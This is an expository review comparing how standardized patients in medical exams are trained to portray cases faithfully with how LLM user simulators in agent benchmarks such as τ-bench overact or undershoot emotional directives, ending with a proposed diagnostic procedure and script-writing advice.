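# Standardized-patient fidelity controls and exaggerated behavior in LLM user simulators

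## Trained patients and simulated users: what each is for

A standardized patient (SP) is a person trained to portray a patient realistically and in the same way for every learner or examinee. Medical schools use SPs to teach students to interview and examine patients, and to test those skills. An LLM user simulator has a comparable role in evaluating artificial intelligence. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, plays the customer or user while the system being evaluated, the agent, tries to help. Evaluators score the student or the agent, not the SP or the simulator.

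Medical educators have spent about sixty years learning to keep an SP's performance close to the written case. Builders of AI agents came to this problem recently. When told "You are extremely distraught", some models playing customers behave in ways that no real customer would. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) named this fault directive amplification in *RealUserSim*. A directive is a hand-written instruction about the simulated user's tone, emotion or manner, not the facts of the task.

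### Where standardized patients came from

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, recruited the first standardized patient, a Ms McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. He based the part on a real patient at Los Angeles County Hospital, according to I.M. Matters' *The role of a lifetime in medical education* (2018). McWilliams learned to show paralysis, abnormal reflexes in both feet, partial loss of sensation and blindness in one eye. She also learned to show the real patient's anxiety, according to a history by UMass Chan Medical School, and after each encounter she filled in a checklist of the student's actions for the examiner.

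Barrows and his colleague Stephen Abrahamson published the method in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) dates the method's beginning to 1964, while *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1950s and credits the physician Paula Stillman alongside Barrows. Many doctors thought the idea too "Hollywood", and *Finding Flourishing in Neurology* recounts that medical faculty doubted students could learn anything from "fake" patients.

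Despite the doubts, medical schools and licensing bodies adopted standardized patients (SPs). According to SIU School of Medicine's *Model Patients, Model Medical School*, Southern Illinois University introduced its first comprehensive examination with SPs in 1986. Canada and the United States later added SPs to their national licensing examinations. For some years from August 2004, the American examination required candidates to see a series of SPs, take a history from each and carry out a physical examination. *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, a 2023 literature review, reports that 187 of 195 accredited American medical school campuses advertised SPs on their websites.

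According to the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE), the field's international body, the word "standardized" came in with this testing. Before that, people mostly spoke of simulated patients, and many authors still use the two terms interchangeably. Chaturvedi and Chandra (2010) distinguish them in *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training*. For Barrows, a simulated patient was a healthy person carefully coached to present a real patient's signs and symptoms. A 1993 consensus statement instead defined standardized patients by the consistency of their portrayal, and included people who really have the disease and portray their own case.

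Lewis and colleagues place SP work on a continuum. At one end is the practice session, where an SP can respond freely to what the learner needs. At the other is the high-stakes examination, where the SP must behave in a highly repeatable way to give each learner "a fair and equal chance".

### How a station runs, and whose score it is

Such an examination is usually an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through timed stations, many of them with an SP. Tufts Now's *By Playing a Role, Standardized Patients Help Future Doctors Improve Their Skills* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, with one SP in each exam room and students moving from room to room.

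The SP and the candidate receive different written instructions. Chaturvedi and Chandra reproduce a pair from a teaching version of the OSCE at a psychiatric institute in Bangalore. The performer's sheet describes a 21-year-old management student who has been afraid of all vehicles since a bus accident four months ago, whose work and social life are suffering, and whose doctor has made a referral for poor sleep. The interviewer's sheet includes the accident and the sleep problem, but not the fear of vehicles, and asks for an assessment. The interviewer has ten minutes to discover the fear by asking questions, so a performer who volunteers it in the first sentence changes what is being tested.

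These performers were trainee psychiatrists who had received the role about an hour beforehand, and 12 of the 15 said afterwards that they needed more input to make the role clear. A performer given a paragraph of case history has to invent much of the role.

Invention matters most where several people play the same part. The San Diego Reader described an examination day in 2006 with four complaints spread over twelve rooms: three actors with diarrhea, three with insomnia, three short of breath, three young women coughing up blood. The actors were both the test and its graders. Suppose two third-year students interview two different insomniacs. The gap between their scores then has at least three parts:

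score gap = gap in skill + gap in portrayal + noise

If two actors play the same patient with insomnia, and one volunteers that she drinks in the evenings while the other waits to be asked, the second actor's student may lose a mark because of that difference. No one could tell from the score sheet whether the actor or the student was responsible.

Lewis and colleagues define standardization as consistency and accuracy together, because consistency alone is not enough. If all three insomniacs were equally and absurdly hostile, the portrayal gap would be zero and the comparison between students would look fair, but the scores would measure how students cope with a patient they will never meet. Even the ranking could be wrong, since the student who is best with hostile people may not be the best with tired ones. The accuracy half of standardization is portrayal fidelity, which is how closely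 a performance matches the written case in facts, behavior and strength of emotion.

In the Norwegian study *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, Gude, Grimstad and colleagues (2015) prepared their actors more carefully than most. Four professional actresses spent a full day with a theatre instructor working on a single part, a 43-year-old woman who has seen blood on the toilet paper and fears the bowel cancer that killed her mother. They played her in 67 consultations, and each young doctor met only one of the four. The satisfaction scores they gave the doctors did not differ significantly between actresses. This is more reassuring about the scores than about the acting, because the comparison did not rate the performances against the script. With fewer than twenty consultations per actress, it could also easily have missed a modest difference.

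In the 2017 standards by Lewis and colleagues, ASPE tried to define what a competent SP program does. A group of North American specialists began the work in December 2013 using a modified Delphi process, in which experts revise a text over successive rounds until they agree. Reviewers from other continents joined later. The standards cover five domains, each divided into principles and numbered practices: a safe work environment, case development, SP training, program management and professional development. Under the standards, educators should base cases on authentic problems, avoid stereotypes, and include the patient's affect and demeanor in the information given to the SP. They should also ensure that portrayal is consistent and accurate, both within one SP's work and across everyone who plays the role.

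The document is expert consensus. By its own account, it draws on evidence and practice, and some of its guidance is aspirational. Its practice on consistency sets no numerical threshold. Wallace and colleagues, writing as elected leaders of ASPE, report that the standards now underpin an accreditation scheme and that a first major revision is due in 2026. They also see artificial intelligence coming into the field, and give the example of a system that detects whether a learner has found the liver while the person being examined reports on pressure and comfort. They do not discuss using a language model in place of the patient.

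### One simulated customer, step by step

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, give the simulator's task a compact form. At each turn it draws the user's next message from a probability distribution

P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ)

where uₜ is the message, Cₜ₋₁ the conversation so far and Ψ whatever the designer has supplied about the user. Older simulators for recommendation systems needed large amounts of user data and served one form of recommendation only. With an LLM, Ψ can be a paragraph of English. The result is cheap: when Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, ran customer-service conversations this way, the simulated user cost 23 cents per task.

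τ-bench, short for Tool-Agent-User benchmark, is among the best-known tests of this kind. An agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and a program scores the agent on the final state of a database. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a written policy to follow and a set of tools, which are functions that look up or change records. The simulated customer has a hidden instruction that the agent never sees, and has no view of the agent's tool calls.

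In the first retail task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has a postcode and an order number. He wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with colored backlighting is in stock, he will take one without a backlight. The instruction ends by describing him as "detail-oriented" and wanting to make sure "everything is addressed in one go".

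Yao and colleagues print the whole conversation that followed, with GPT-4o, then a leading model, as the agent. The simulated Rossi opened by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". When the agent asked for his email address, he said he was not comfortable sharing it and offered his name and postcode, though nothing in the instruction told him to withhold it. The agent looked up his account and asked which items he meant, and he described only the keyboard. The agent searched the stock and offered two models. He agreed to the one without a backlight, and the agent called the exchange tool. He mentioned the thermostat only after that. The agent found a suitable one and called the tool again, but the database returned an error because the shop allows one exchange per order and the first call had already used it. The agent passed him to a human colleague.

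The final check is mechanical. The reward is the product of two terms, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The correct outcome in Rossi's task was a single exchange covering both items, so the agent scored zero.

Yao and colleagues class this as a wrong decision by the agent, which had the rule in its policy and had heard that there was more than one exchange. But a man who wants everything settled in one go would probably have named the thermostat when the agent asked for the items. The simulator's general prompt, reproduced in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), discourages this. Under that prompt, the simulated user must write one line at a time, hold back whatever the current step does not require, invent no missing facts,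 and stick to the personality in the instruction. Yao and colleagues answer that real customers do not know a shop's rules either, and that a good agent should cope. That is a fair defense of the task, but the performer is still partly responsible for the score of zero, as with the reticent insomniac.

The same doubt applies to the benchmark's reliability measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% in all of eight attempts. The instruction and the database stay the same between attempts, but the simulated customer's wording varies because it is sampled again each time. The designers consider this variation useful because an agent should be able to handle it. An OSCE director would first want to know how much of the variation stayed within what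 the case allows.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulators with 451 real people, who played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent and scoring. Later audits, however, found faults in some of the tasks and their scoring.

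### Facts and directives

Rossi's detail-mindedness is a mild directive. Others are stronger, such as the one that describes a retail customer as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Neither term of the reward depends on how sad she sounds, so the agent passes or fails on the same database entry either way.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the mixture with an airline passenger's instruction: "You are upset and insist on receiving compensation. Your booking number is ABC123." The booking number is a task fact, and so is the compensation, because it is the outcome the passenger wants. "Upset" and "insist" are directives. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to separate task facts from directives throughout τ-bench so that they could run every task with and without the directives. Seshadri and colleagues did something similar by hand or by rule. Their version of Rossi's task keeps the keyboard and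 the thermostat but drops the sentence about being detail-oriented.

A simulated user's emotional behavior cannot always be separated from the task. Under τ-bench's airline policy, the agent may offer a compensation certificate only to a passenger who complains and explicitly asks for one, so editing out the complaint along with the bad temper changes the correct answer. In another airline task, the passenger must insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. That instruction specifies how much to insist, whereas an instruction to be "upset" leaves the model playing the passenger to decide how upset to be.

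An SP faces the same gap in a script and fills it from experience. The actress who plays the woman afraid of bowel cancer has been ill herself, has sat with worried relatives, and has learned over a lifetime how much fear people show a stranger. A language model draws instead on text about such people and on its training to follow instructions. Without directives, the models that Zhu and colleagues tested spoke like cooperative assistants. When given a directive, several exaggerated the behavior it called for. The training may explain both results, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

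Some of what ASPE asks for doesn't obviously apply to a simulator, such as limits on rotations, the right to decline a role, and time to step out of a distressing one. Much of the rest concerns the performance itself. Educators write down the patient's demeanor, rehearse it, correct it, and compare performers, and all of these steps are possible with a model. It is unclear whether they would restrain a model's exaggeration. They might work on standardized patients because they specify the performance well, in which case they should also work on a model that follows instructions. Or they might work because the person being corrected already knows what a frightened patient is like, in which case they may not work on a model.

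## Diagnosing exaggeration in a simulated user

Exaggeration in a simulated customer, such as sobbing into a chat window, is easy to recognize but harder to trace, because it may come from the directive, from the way the model plays any customer, or from the task. Zhu and colleagues tried to isolate the directive's effect by running τ-bench with and without its directives, using six models in turn as the simulated customer. The agent was always GPT-4.1 on its least random setting, and the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks were the same each time.

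### The same tasks with and without directives

When the prompt said "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote a greeting surrounded by descriptions, in asterisks, of sobbing and choking back tears. GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." Both models followed the instruction, but only GPT-4o's line could pass for a customer's message.

Zhu and colleagues counted this kind of behavior in four of the six models. Without the directives, role-play markers, their term for actions between asterisks, fell from 8.6% to 0.9% of Llama 3-70b's messages. GPT-5-mini overacted by complaining at length instead. Its use of frustration words fell from 16.7% to 2.1%, and its average message fell from 1,218 characters, roughly 200 words, to 514. GPT-4o hardly changed. The table shows these counts and the agent's success rates, with the figure for directives first in each cell and the figure without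 them second.

| Simulated customer | Role-play markers (%) | Frustration words (%) | Retail success (%) | Airline success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.9 | 60.5 → 77.2 | 52 → 50 |
| GPT-5-mini | – | 16.7 → 2.1 | 49.1 → 50.9 | 42 → 48 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 75.4 → 77.2 | 46 → 48 |
| Llama 3-70b | 8.6 → 0.9 | – | 64.0 → 69.3 | 56 → 54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.4 → 10.9 | 8.2 → 2.0 | 53.5 → 63.2 | 44 → 38 |
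| Claude 3 Sonnet | – | – | 65.8 → 72.8 | 52 → 52 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the dramatic behavior in the original benchmark is entirely due to directives. That fits Llama 3-70b but is too strong for gpt-oss-20b, which still put actions between asterisks in about one message in nine when its instructions didn't call for emotion, so some of the behavior comes from the model itself. An evaluator who ran only the version with directives would have attributed all of it to them.

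### Does overacting lower the score?

Without directives, the agent's average retail success rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, and it rose with all six simulators. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that directives add artificial difficulty to the benchmark. They also argue that amplification undermines the benchmark's validity. A reader could easily infer from these two claims that overacting made the agent fail.

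If it were, the agent should have gained most with the simulators that overacted most. Instead, the largest gain, 16.7 points or 19 tasks out of 114, came with GPT-4o, which hardly overacted. With GPT-5-mini, which overacted a great deal, the agent gained only 1.8 points, or two tasks.

So a directive can make a task harder without any theatrical behavior. A customer told to be "very brief" may leave out a detail that the agent needs, and counting sobs or angry words won't detect the omission. GPT-4o may also have overacted in ways that the counts missed, and transcripts from another study give this some support. The editing itself may also have made some tasks easier for reasons unrelated to emotion, either by making the instructions clearer or by losing an awkward condition. Zhu and colleagues found GPT-4o more reliable than pattern matching at separating facts from directives, but they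 give no error rate.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report that with GPT-4o as the customer and no directives, the agent's airline success rate was 42% in one run and 50% in another. For two runs of 114 tasks, treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about six points. GPT-4o's gain is nearly three times that, so it is probably real. The gains with Llama 3-70b and Claude 3 Sonnet are each about one standard error, which is weak evidence on its own. All six results moved in the same direction, which is better evidence, but the runs shared their tasks and agent, so they are not six independent confirmations.

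In the airline tasks, the average barely changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that airline directives contain both useful cues about how to proceed and pressure on the agent, and that these effects roughly cancel out. They did not test this explanation, and with 50 tasks, a single task can change the average by two points.

All six simulators date from 2024 or 2025, and none is a leading model now. A more basic limit is that no people took part, so the experiment compares models only with themselves. Typing "sobbing" between asterisks is clearly exaggerated even without a human comparison, because customers don't do it, but judging the frustration words requires one. Their rise from 2.1% to 16.7% is a strong response to instructions to be upset, but it is too strong only if people given the same instructions would respond less.

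### People playing the same customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to providing that missing group. The 451 participants, recruited online in the United States, played customers using τ-bench's own instructions, including those about personality, and 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent for both the people and the models. Three separate groups of people each covered the full set of tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

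The simulated users were mostly too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", made a mistake with the details and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o introduced itself in full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method, and finished in three turns.

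Unrealistically helpful simulated customers raise an agent's score. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. *Lost in Simulation* also reports that simulated users are more polite than people and ask more questions. Removing every directive from a benchmark therefore stops the sobbing but leaves the customer unrealistically helpful.

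Another retail task in the same study bears on GPT-4o's apparent immunity to directives. The customer wants to exchange a luggage set for the same one in red. The human participant asked, a little doubtfully, "Is that even possible?" GPT-4o, given the same instruction, wrote "Oh no, maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today!" It also offered another email address and begged for it to work. This is clearly overacted, though it contains no asterisks and very little that a list of frustration words would catch. Zhou and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a pattern, so it cannot show how common such lines are. They also found that GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns across the benchmark, twice the human rate of 7.3%.

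Paid role-players are also an imperfect reference. They don't have the problem they describe, and a person told to be distraught about a stranger's flight may show less distress than a stranded passenger would. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared simulators with real users instead, and reports that the real users' language was more direct and more emotionally charged than the simulators', especially about failed services and deliveries, and was often confrontational. If role-players are calmer than the customers they portray, a simulator that matches them is still too calm, and one that looks exaggerated beside them may be less exaggerated than it seems.

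### A prompt meant to correct the default

One remedy for simulators that are too cooperative by default is to tell them how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 of the tasks, half airline and half retail. Their persona prompt, based on their own findings, asked the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. The table compares GPT-5-mini under this prompt with GPT-5-mini under the standard prompt and with people on the same tasks. Except in the second row, the figures are percentages of the customer's turns.

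| Behavior | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two turns | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Asking for clarification | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Use of dashes | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changing strategy | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Politeness and the early release of information moved about halfway toward the human level. The prompt doubled uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate. Emotion had matched the human rate exactly but fell to half of it, although the prompt asked for frustration. GPT-5-mini's score on the study's 0-to-100 index of overall resemblance to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulated user and with people, calculated over groups of tasks of similar difficulty,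 widened from 0.18 to 0.29.

The fall in emotion is the least secure of these results. If each conversation had about six customer turns, the 50 conversations had about 300 in total, and the difference between 1.3% and 0.7% would be two turns. The prompt also tied frustration to errors, so the model had few occasions to show frustration if the agent made few errors that the customer could see. The doubling of uncertainty involves many more turns and is harder to dismiss. Zhou and colleagues describe the test as a small initial experiment and don't claim that prompting can never close the gap.

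Even so, the test shows that directives don't always amplify behavior. With the same prompt, one model showed more uncertainty than humans and less emotion, while its politeness improved. A single rating of how exaggerated the customer seemed would have averaged these results and could have come out close to normal.

With τ-bench's ordinary instructions, Zhu and colleagues found frustration words from GPT-5-mini at a rate of 16.7%, while Zhou and colleagues found that it expressed emotion at the human rate of 1.3%. These figures are not directly comparable because the two teams used different word lists, agents and selections of tasks. Still, the same model looks the most exaggerated under one list and not exaggerated at all under the other, which is a good reason to apply the same count to people and models before calling either figure high.

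### Caricature without a directive

A short directive leaves the strength of an emotion open, and research on simulated social media users suggests that more information about the person doesn't settle it. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same posts as the real person, so every simulated reply had a human counterpart. In one version, the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning. In the richer version, it gave the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets.

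The richer prompt made the imitations more consistent but less realistic. When DeepSeek, one of the models, imitated Republican users, the share of its replies that leaned Republican rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. About one in eight human tweets contained an emoji, and fewer than one in 25 contained a hashtag. Mistral, another model, used them in over 49% of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the people it was imitating.

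Nudo and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply as rude as their subjects. For each simulated reply they computed

P(t) = (number of the user's 30 tweets with toxicity ≤ t) / 30

where t is the reply's own toxicity, as scored by a widely used classifier. If a model imitated the whole range of a person's tone, its replies would fall evenly across that range and P would average about one half. For nearly all the models, P tended to be higher. For the two Google models there was a sharp peak at 1, meaning replies at least as toxic as the worst of the 30 examples. The models had picked out the person's angriest moments and treated them as typical.

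No one had asked for rudeness, so this is not directive amplification, but the result is similar. With the richer prompt, however, the larger Google model matched users' politics better than any other model, though it was still more toxic than they were. The study's design may also have encouraged exaggeration, because all 30 tweets came from a political dataset and the prompt told the model that they showed the user's personality. A person known only through political tweets will look more political than they are. The study also covers only single replies on one subject, an election, so its results may not apply to a simulated customer asking about a late parcel. For simulator design, the relevant finding is that real examples of a person's writing do not by themselves determine how strongly a model expresses that person's traits. Zhu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when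 they built profiles from real users' conversations.

### Newer models

Later studies include models from 2026. None repeats the comparison with and without directives alongside people, but each covers part of it.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the closest comparison with real users. It uses WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and selects moments when the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. A simulator reads the conversation up to that point and writes the user's next message, with no instruction about mood. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 33.8% and 25.6% of the time, respectively. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0%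 of challenges and Claude Opus 5.5 after 43.4%, compared with about 21% for the real users in that sample. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less than real users did.

On this measure, most of the newer models are more combative than people by default, whereas Zhou and colleagues' simulators were too agreeable. The settings differ: a customer who wants a refund has a reason to cooperate, while Huang chose moments of open agreement or disagreement about an opinion. A simulator can be too compliant in one setting and too argumentative in the other, so an evaluator cannot assume that one judged "too polite" in shopping tasks will also be too polite in a test of whether an assistant gives in under pressure.

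*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people who played patients with respiratory complaints in 21 recorded interviews. Each model received the clinicians' lines one by one, so it answered exactly what the human performer had answered. A program then classified the emotion in every reply. The models' replies were less often neutral than the performers' and more often expressed fear, disgust or sadness. Neutral replies were less common by about 11 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for GPT-5.2.

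The models were given case histories and a running summary of the patient's state, which included mood, but they were not told to be afraid. Length might explain some of the difference, because the human performers averaged 12.9 words a turn and several models averaged about 40, which gives a classifier more text in which to detect emotion. But Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 13.2 words and was still 12 points less neutral. A simulated patient with a cough who sounds frightened in too many answers is a milder exaggeration than a simulated airline passenger who sobs, and someone reading a single transcript could easily miss it.

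Adjectives can also have too little effect. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models eight customer types to play, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. In one version, each type was a list of traits with a short description and some sample phrases. To test whether the types differed, the researchers calculated how often two conversations by the same type resembled each other more than two by different types, where chance is 0.5. With the trait lists, the nine models that worked in text scored between 0.40 and 0.57, with Claude Opus 5 highest. On this measure, most of the anxious and angry customers wrote almost alike. The measure compares spelling and short runs of letters and had no human reference, so it can show that a type failed to appear but not that it was too strong.

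Benchmark designers still rely on emotional instructions. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) has 580 tasks in ten domains and assigns each simulated user one of 22 emotions, combined with levels of politeness, urgency and trust. A dissatisfied simulated user can end the conversation, and the agent fails if this happens before the task is complete. Exaggeration therefore matters more than it did in τ-bench, where an angry customer who stayed to the end did not affect the final check. If the simulated user runs out of patience sooner than a person would, the agent fails tasks that it would have finished. The paper's four research questions all concern agents, not whether the simulated anger resembles people's.

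### Proposed causes

Researchers have offered several explanations for these errors. The cooperative default is the best understood. Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and the explanation is that the assistant's manner persists when the model plays someone else. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on the same conversation twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. They then averaged the difference over a large set of conversations:

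v = average of (h_user − h_assistant)

where h is the list of activations at one layer of the model. The result, v, is a direction from "assistant" toward "user". To steer the model, they added some of it back while the model was writing:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the size of the activations and α sets the strength of the push. With α at 0.3 the model's requests became shorter and more casual. With the push reversed they became longer and more formal. The direction also pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits that the researchers measured, such as cooperativeness. This is a direct test of sorts, since changing one quantity inside the model changed the behavior as predicted. It does not show that training put the direction there.

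Jeong and colleagues also compared real students with a model playing a struggling mathematics student, and this result matters more for exaggeration. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, while the model did so in 39.4% without steering and in 57.2% with α at 0.3. Mistakes rose from 12.7% to 24.7%, against a human rate of 9.7%. Misunderstandings rose from 3.6% to 18.9%, much closer to the human rate of 21.5%. The same steering therefore made misunderstandings more realistic but exaggerated doubt and mistakes, much as the persona prompt had mixed effects with GPT-5-mini. Perhaps emotional directives overshoot for the same reason, because an intervention strong enough to overcome the assistant's manner is too strong for behavior that was already about right. This is a conjecture, since Jeong and colleagues changed activations, not emotional directives.

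Konnelly and colleagues wrote a prompt that specified how often each feature of style should occur and included rules against assistant-like behavior. When they removed those rules for GPT-5-mini, the agreement between the specified and observed style fell from 0.62 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. The assistant's manner evidently interfered with the role, at least in that model.

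The explanations for overacting itself are weaker. Zhu and colleagues say that models "hyper-interpret" directives, which describes the behavior but doesn't explain it. Nudo and colleagues propose that training gives extra weight to slogans and other striking words because these predict the surrounding text well. They conclude that training, not the prompt, causes the overacting, but they compared two prompts and didn't vary any model's training, so the claim remains untested.

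*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when two open-weight models were steered along 53 traits, exaggerated and emotional styles responded most. In one model, the study's expression score rose 42 points for "hyperbolic" but fell almost 2 for "respectful". Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a model that is already respectful has little room to become more so. That ceiling could help explain caricature in simulated users, if melodrama is one of the few traits that a polite model can still express more strongly.

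Undershooting may come from the models' training. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that neuroticism, the tendency toward anxiety and distress, was hard to induce even with strong persona prompts, and suggested that developers had trained the models to show very little of it. This hypothesis would fit the fall in emotion under Zhou and colleagues' persona prompt. It fits less well with Zhu and colleagues' results, where the same model used frustration words eight times as often with directives as without.

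Huang considered whether simulators push back too much because they know too much. GPT-6 Luna objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user. In one case, the user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole and the assistant agreed, but Luna, writing as that user, explained why the argument fails. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, the effect of the assistant's correctness on Luna's pushback fell from 41 points to 31. But Luna disputed the assistant's mistaken challenges almost as often as before, which excess knowledge alone would not predict. The new prompt also told Luna to react to agreement and disagreement, so the change may only show that Luna followed that instruction.

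The assistant's manner is the only proposed cause supported by experiments that changed it and observed the result. No study here has shown that changing a proposed cause of directive amplification stops the sobbing.

### A diagnostic procedure

An evaluator can detect exaggeration without knowing its cause. The evidence above suggests comparing each simulator with itself and with people.

1. **Write each task twice, with and without the directive.** Every fact, goal and condition should stay the same. Someone should read the pairs, because an instruction to ask for a refund five times is part of the task even though it sounds like a mood.

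2. **Run both versions several times on models from different developers.** Llama 3-70b and GPT-4o gave quite different performances of the same sentence, and a single run can shift an agent's score by as much as the directive does.

3. **Give both versions to people.** The participants should face the same agent through the same chat window, and the evaluator should apply the same counts to their messages. For any behavior, such as frustration words, the comparison is then

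   amplification = (simulator's rate with − without) − (people's rate with − without)

Huang measured sensitivity to disagreement in the same way. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the simulator and people, so the evaluator should report that difference as well. A positive result means the simulator overreacts to the directive, and a negative result means it underreacts. If the result is near zero but both of the simulator's rates are too high, the problem is the model's default behavior, and rewriting the directive will not fix it. For GPT-5-mini's frustration words in Zhu and colleagues' test, the first bracket is 14.6 points, but nobody has measured the second.

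4. **Read a sample of the conversations and compare the agent's success separately.** Reading catches the customer who is "cursed with bad luck" and uses no word on the list. The success rates show whether the directive changed the difficulty of the task, which can happen whether or not anyone overacts.

When recruiting people for both versions is too expensive, records of real customers can partly substitute. They show how often customers swear, plead or give up, but not how much of this behavior a directive would produce in someone playing a customer.

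## Writing the role so that intensity is fixed

The instruction "You are extremely distraught" leaves the model to infer what such a person would type, how often, and when she would calm down. The better standardized-patient cases reduce this guesswork by giving the performer specific instructions.

### What a standardized patient receives

*Role script template for Simulated Participants (SPs)* (Peters, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example from a neurosurgery OSCE. The patient is Petra Schönfeldt, a 45-year-old bookseller with a slipped disc in her neck. A medical student has ten minutes to take her history, test the reflexes, strength and feeling in her arms, and suggest a diagnosis.

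The SP speaks the opening lines word for word, starting with "My doctor sent me here!" They mention months of pain in the neck and arm, two days of weakness, and trouble reaching the high shelves at work. After that she volunteers nothing. Each block of her history has a number for her willingness to talk about it:

1. She brings it up herself.
2. She tells the student willingly, but only in answer to a question.
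3. She sees no point in the topic and answers briefly.
4. She is ashamed of it and answers only once she feels safe.

Nearly all of Petra's history is at level 2. The script also specifies each movement in the physical examination. She turns her head only 10 to 20 degrees to the right, and her right arm gives way when the student pushes down on it, while her left arm holds.

No script can anticipate every question, so Petra's includes a rule that anything it doesn't mention is normal, unknown or something to deny. At Emory University, SPs simply answer "no" to any question without a scripted answer. Upstate Medical University lets SPs improvise when necessary if they keep to the tone and content of the case. Improvised answers sound more natural, but two SPs may invent different facts, which is a problem in an examination.

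Petra's script also has two optional cues. For instance, if the student doesn't explain the next steps, the SP may ask, "What will happen next?" Leaving the choice to the SP keeps the conversation from sounding mechanical, but it gives some students a hint that others don't get.

### How cases limit emotion

Petra's pain is low at rest and reaches 7 to 8 out of 10 when she moves her head. After a careless turn, the SP pauses briefly, grimaces, and carries on. Two performers might grimace differently, but neither would have reason to groan through the whole interview.

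Case authors can limit emotions in the same way. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) studied an examination in which four SPs played the same woman, who was concerned about her father's memory. The researchers based a checklist on the SPs' training booklets, including the items that the SP "seemed worried but composed" and "cried once or twice during silence". The first item limits how worried the SP should seem. The second specifies how often and when she should cry, so an SP who sobbed throughout would fail it, as would one who never cried. Physicians judged that the SPs met both items in all 24 recorded encounters. Trained performers can evidently follow such instructions, although the study did not compare them with SPs whose instructions simply said "upset".

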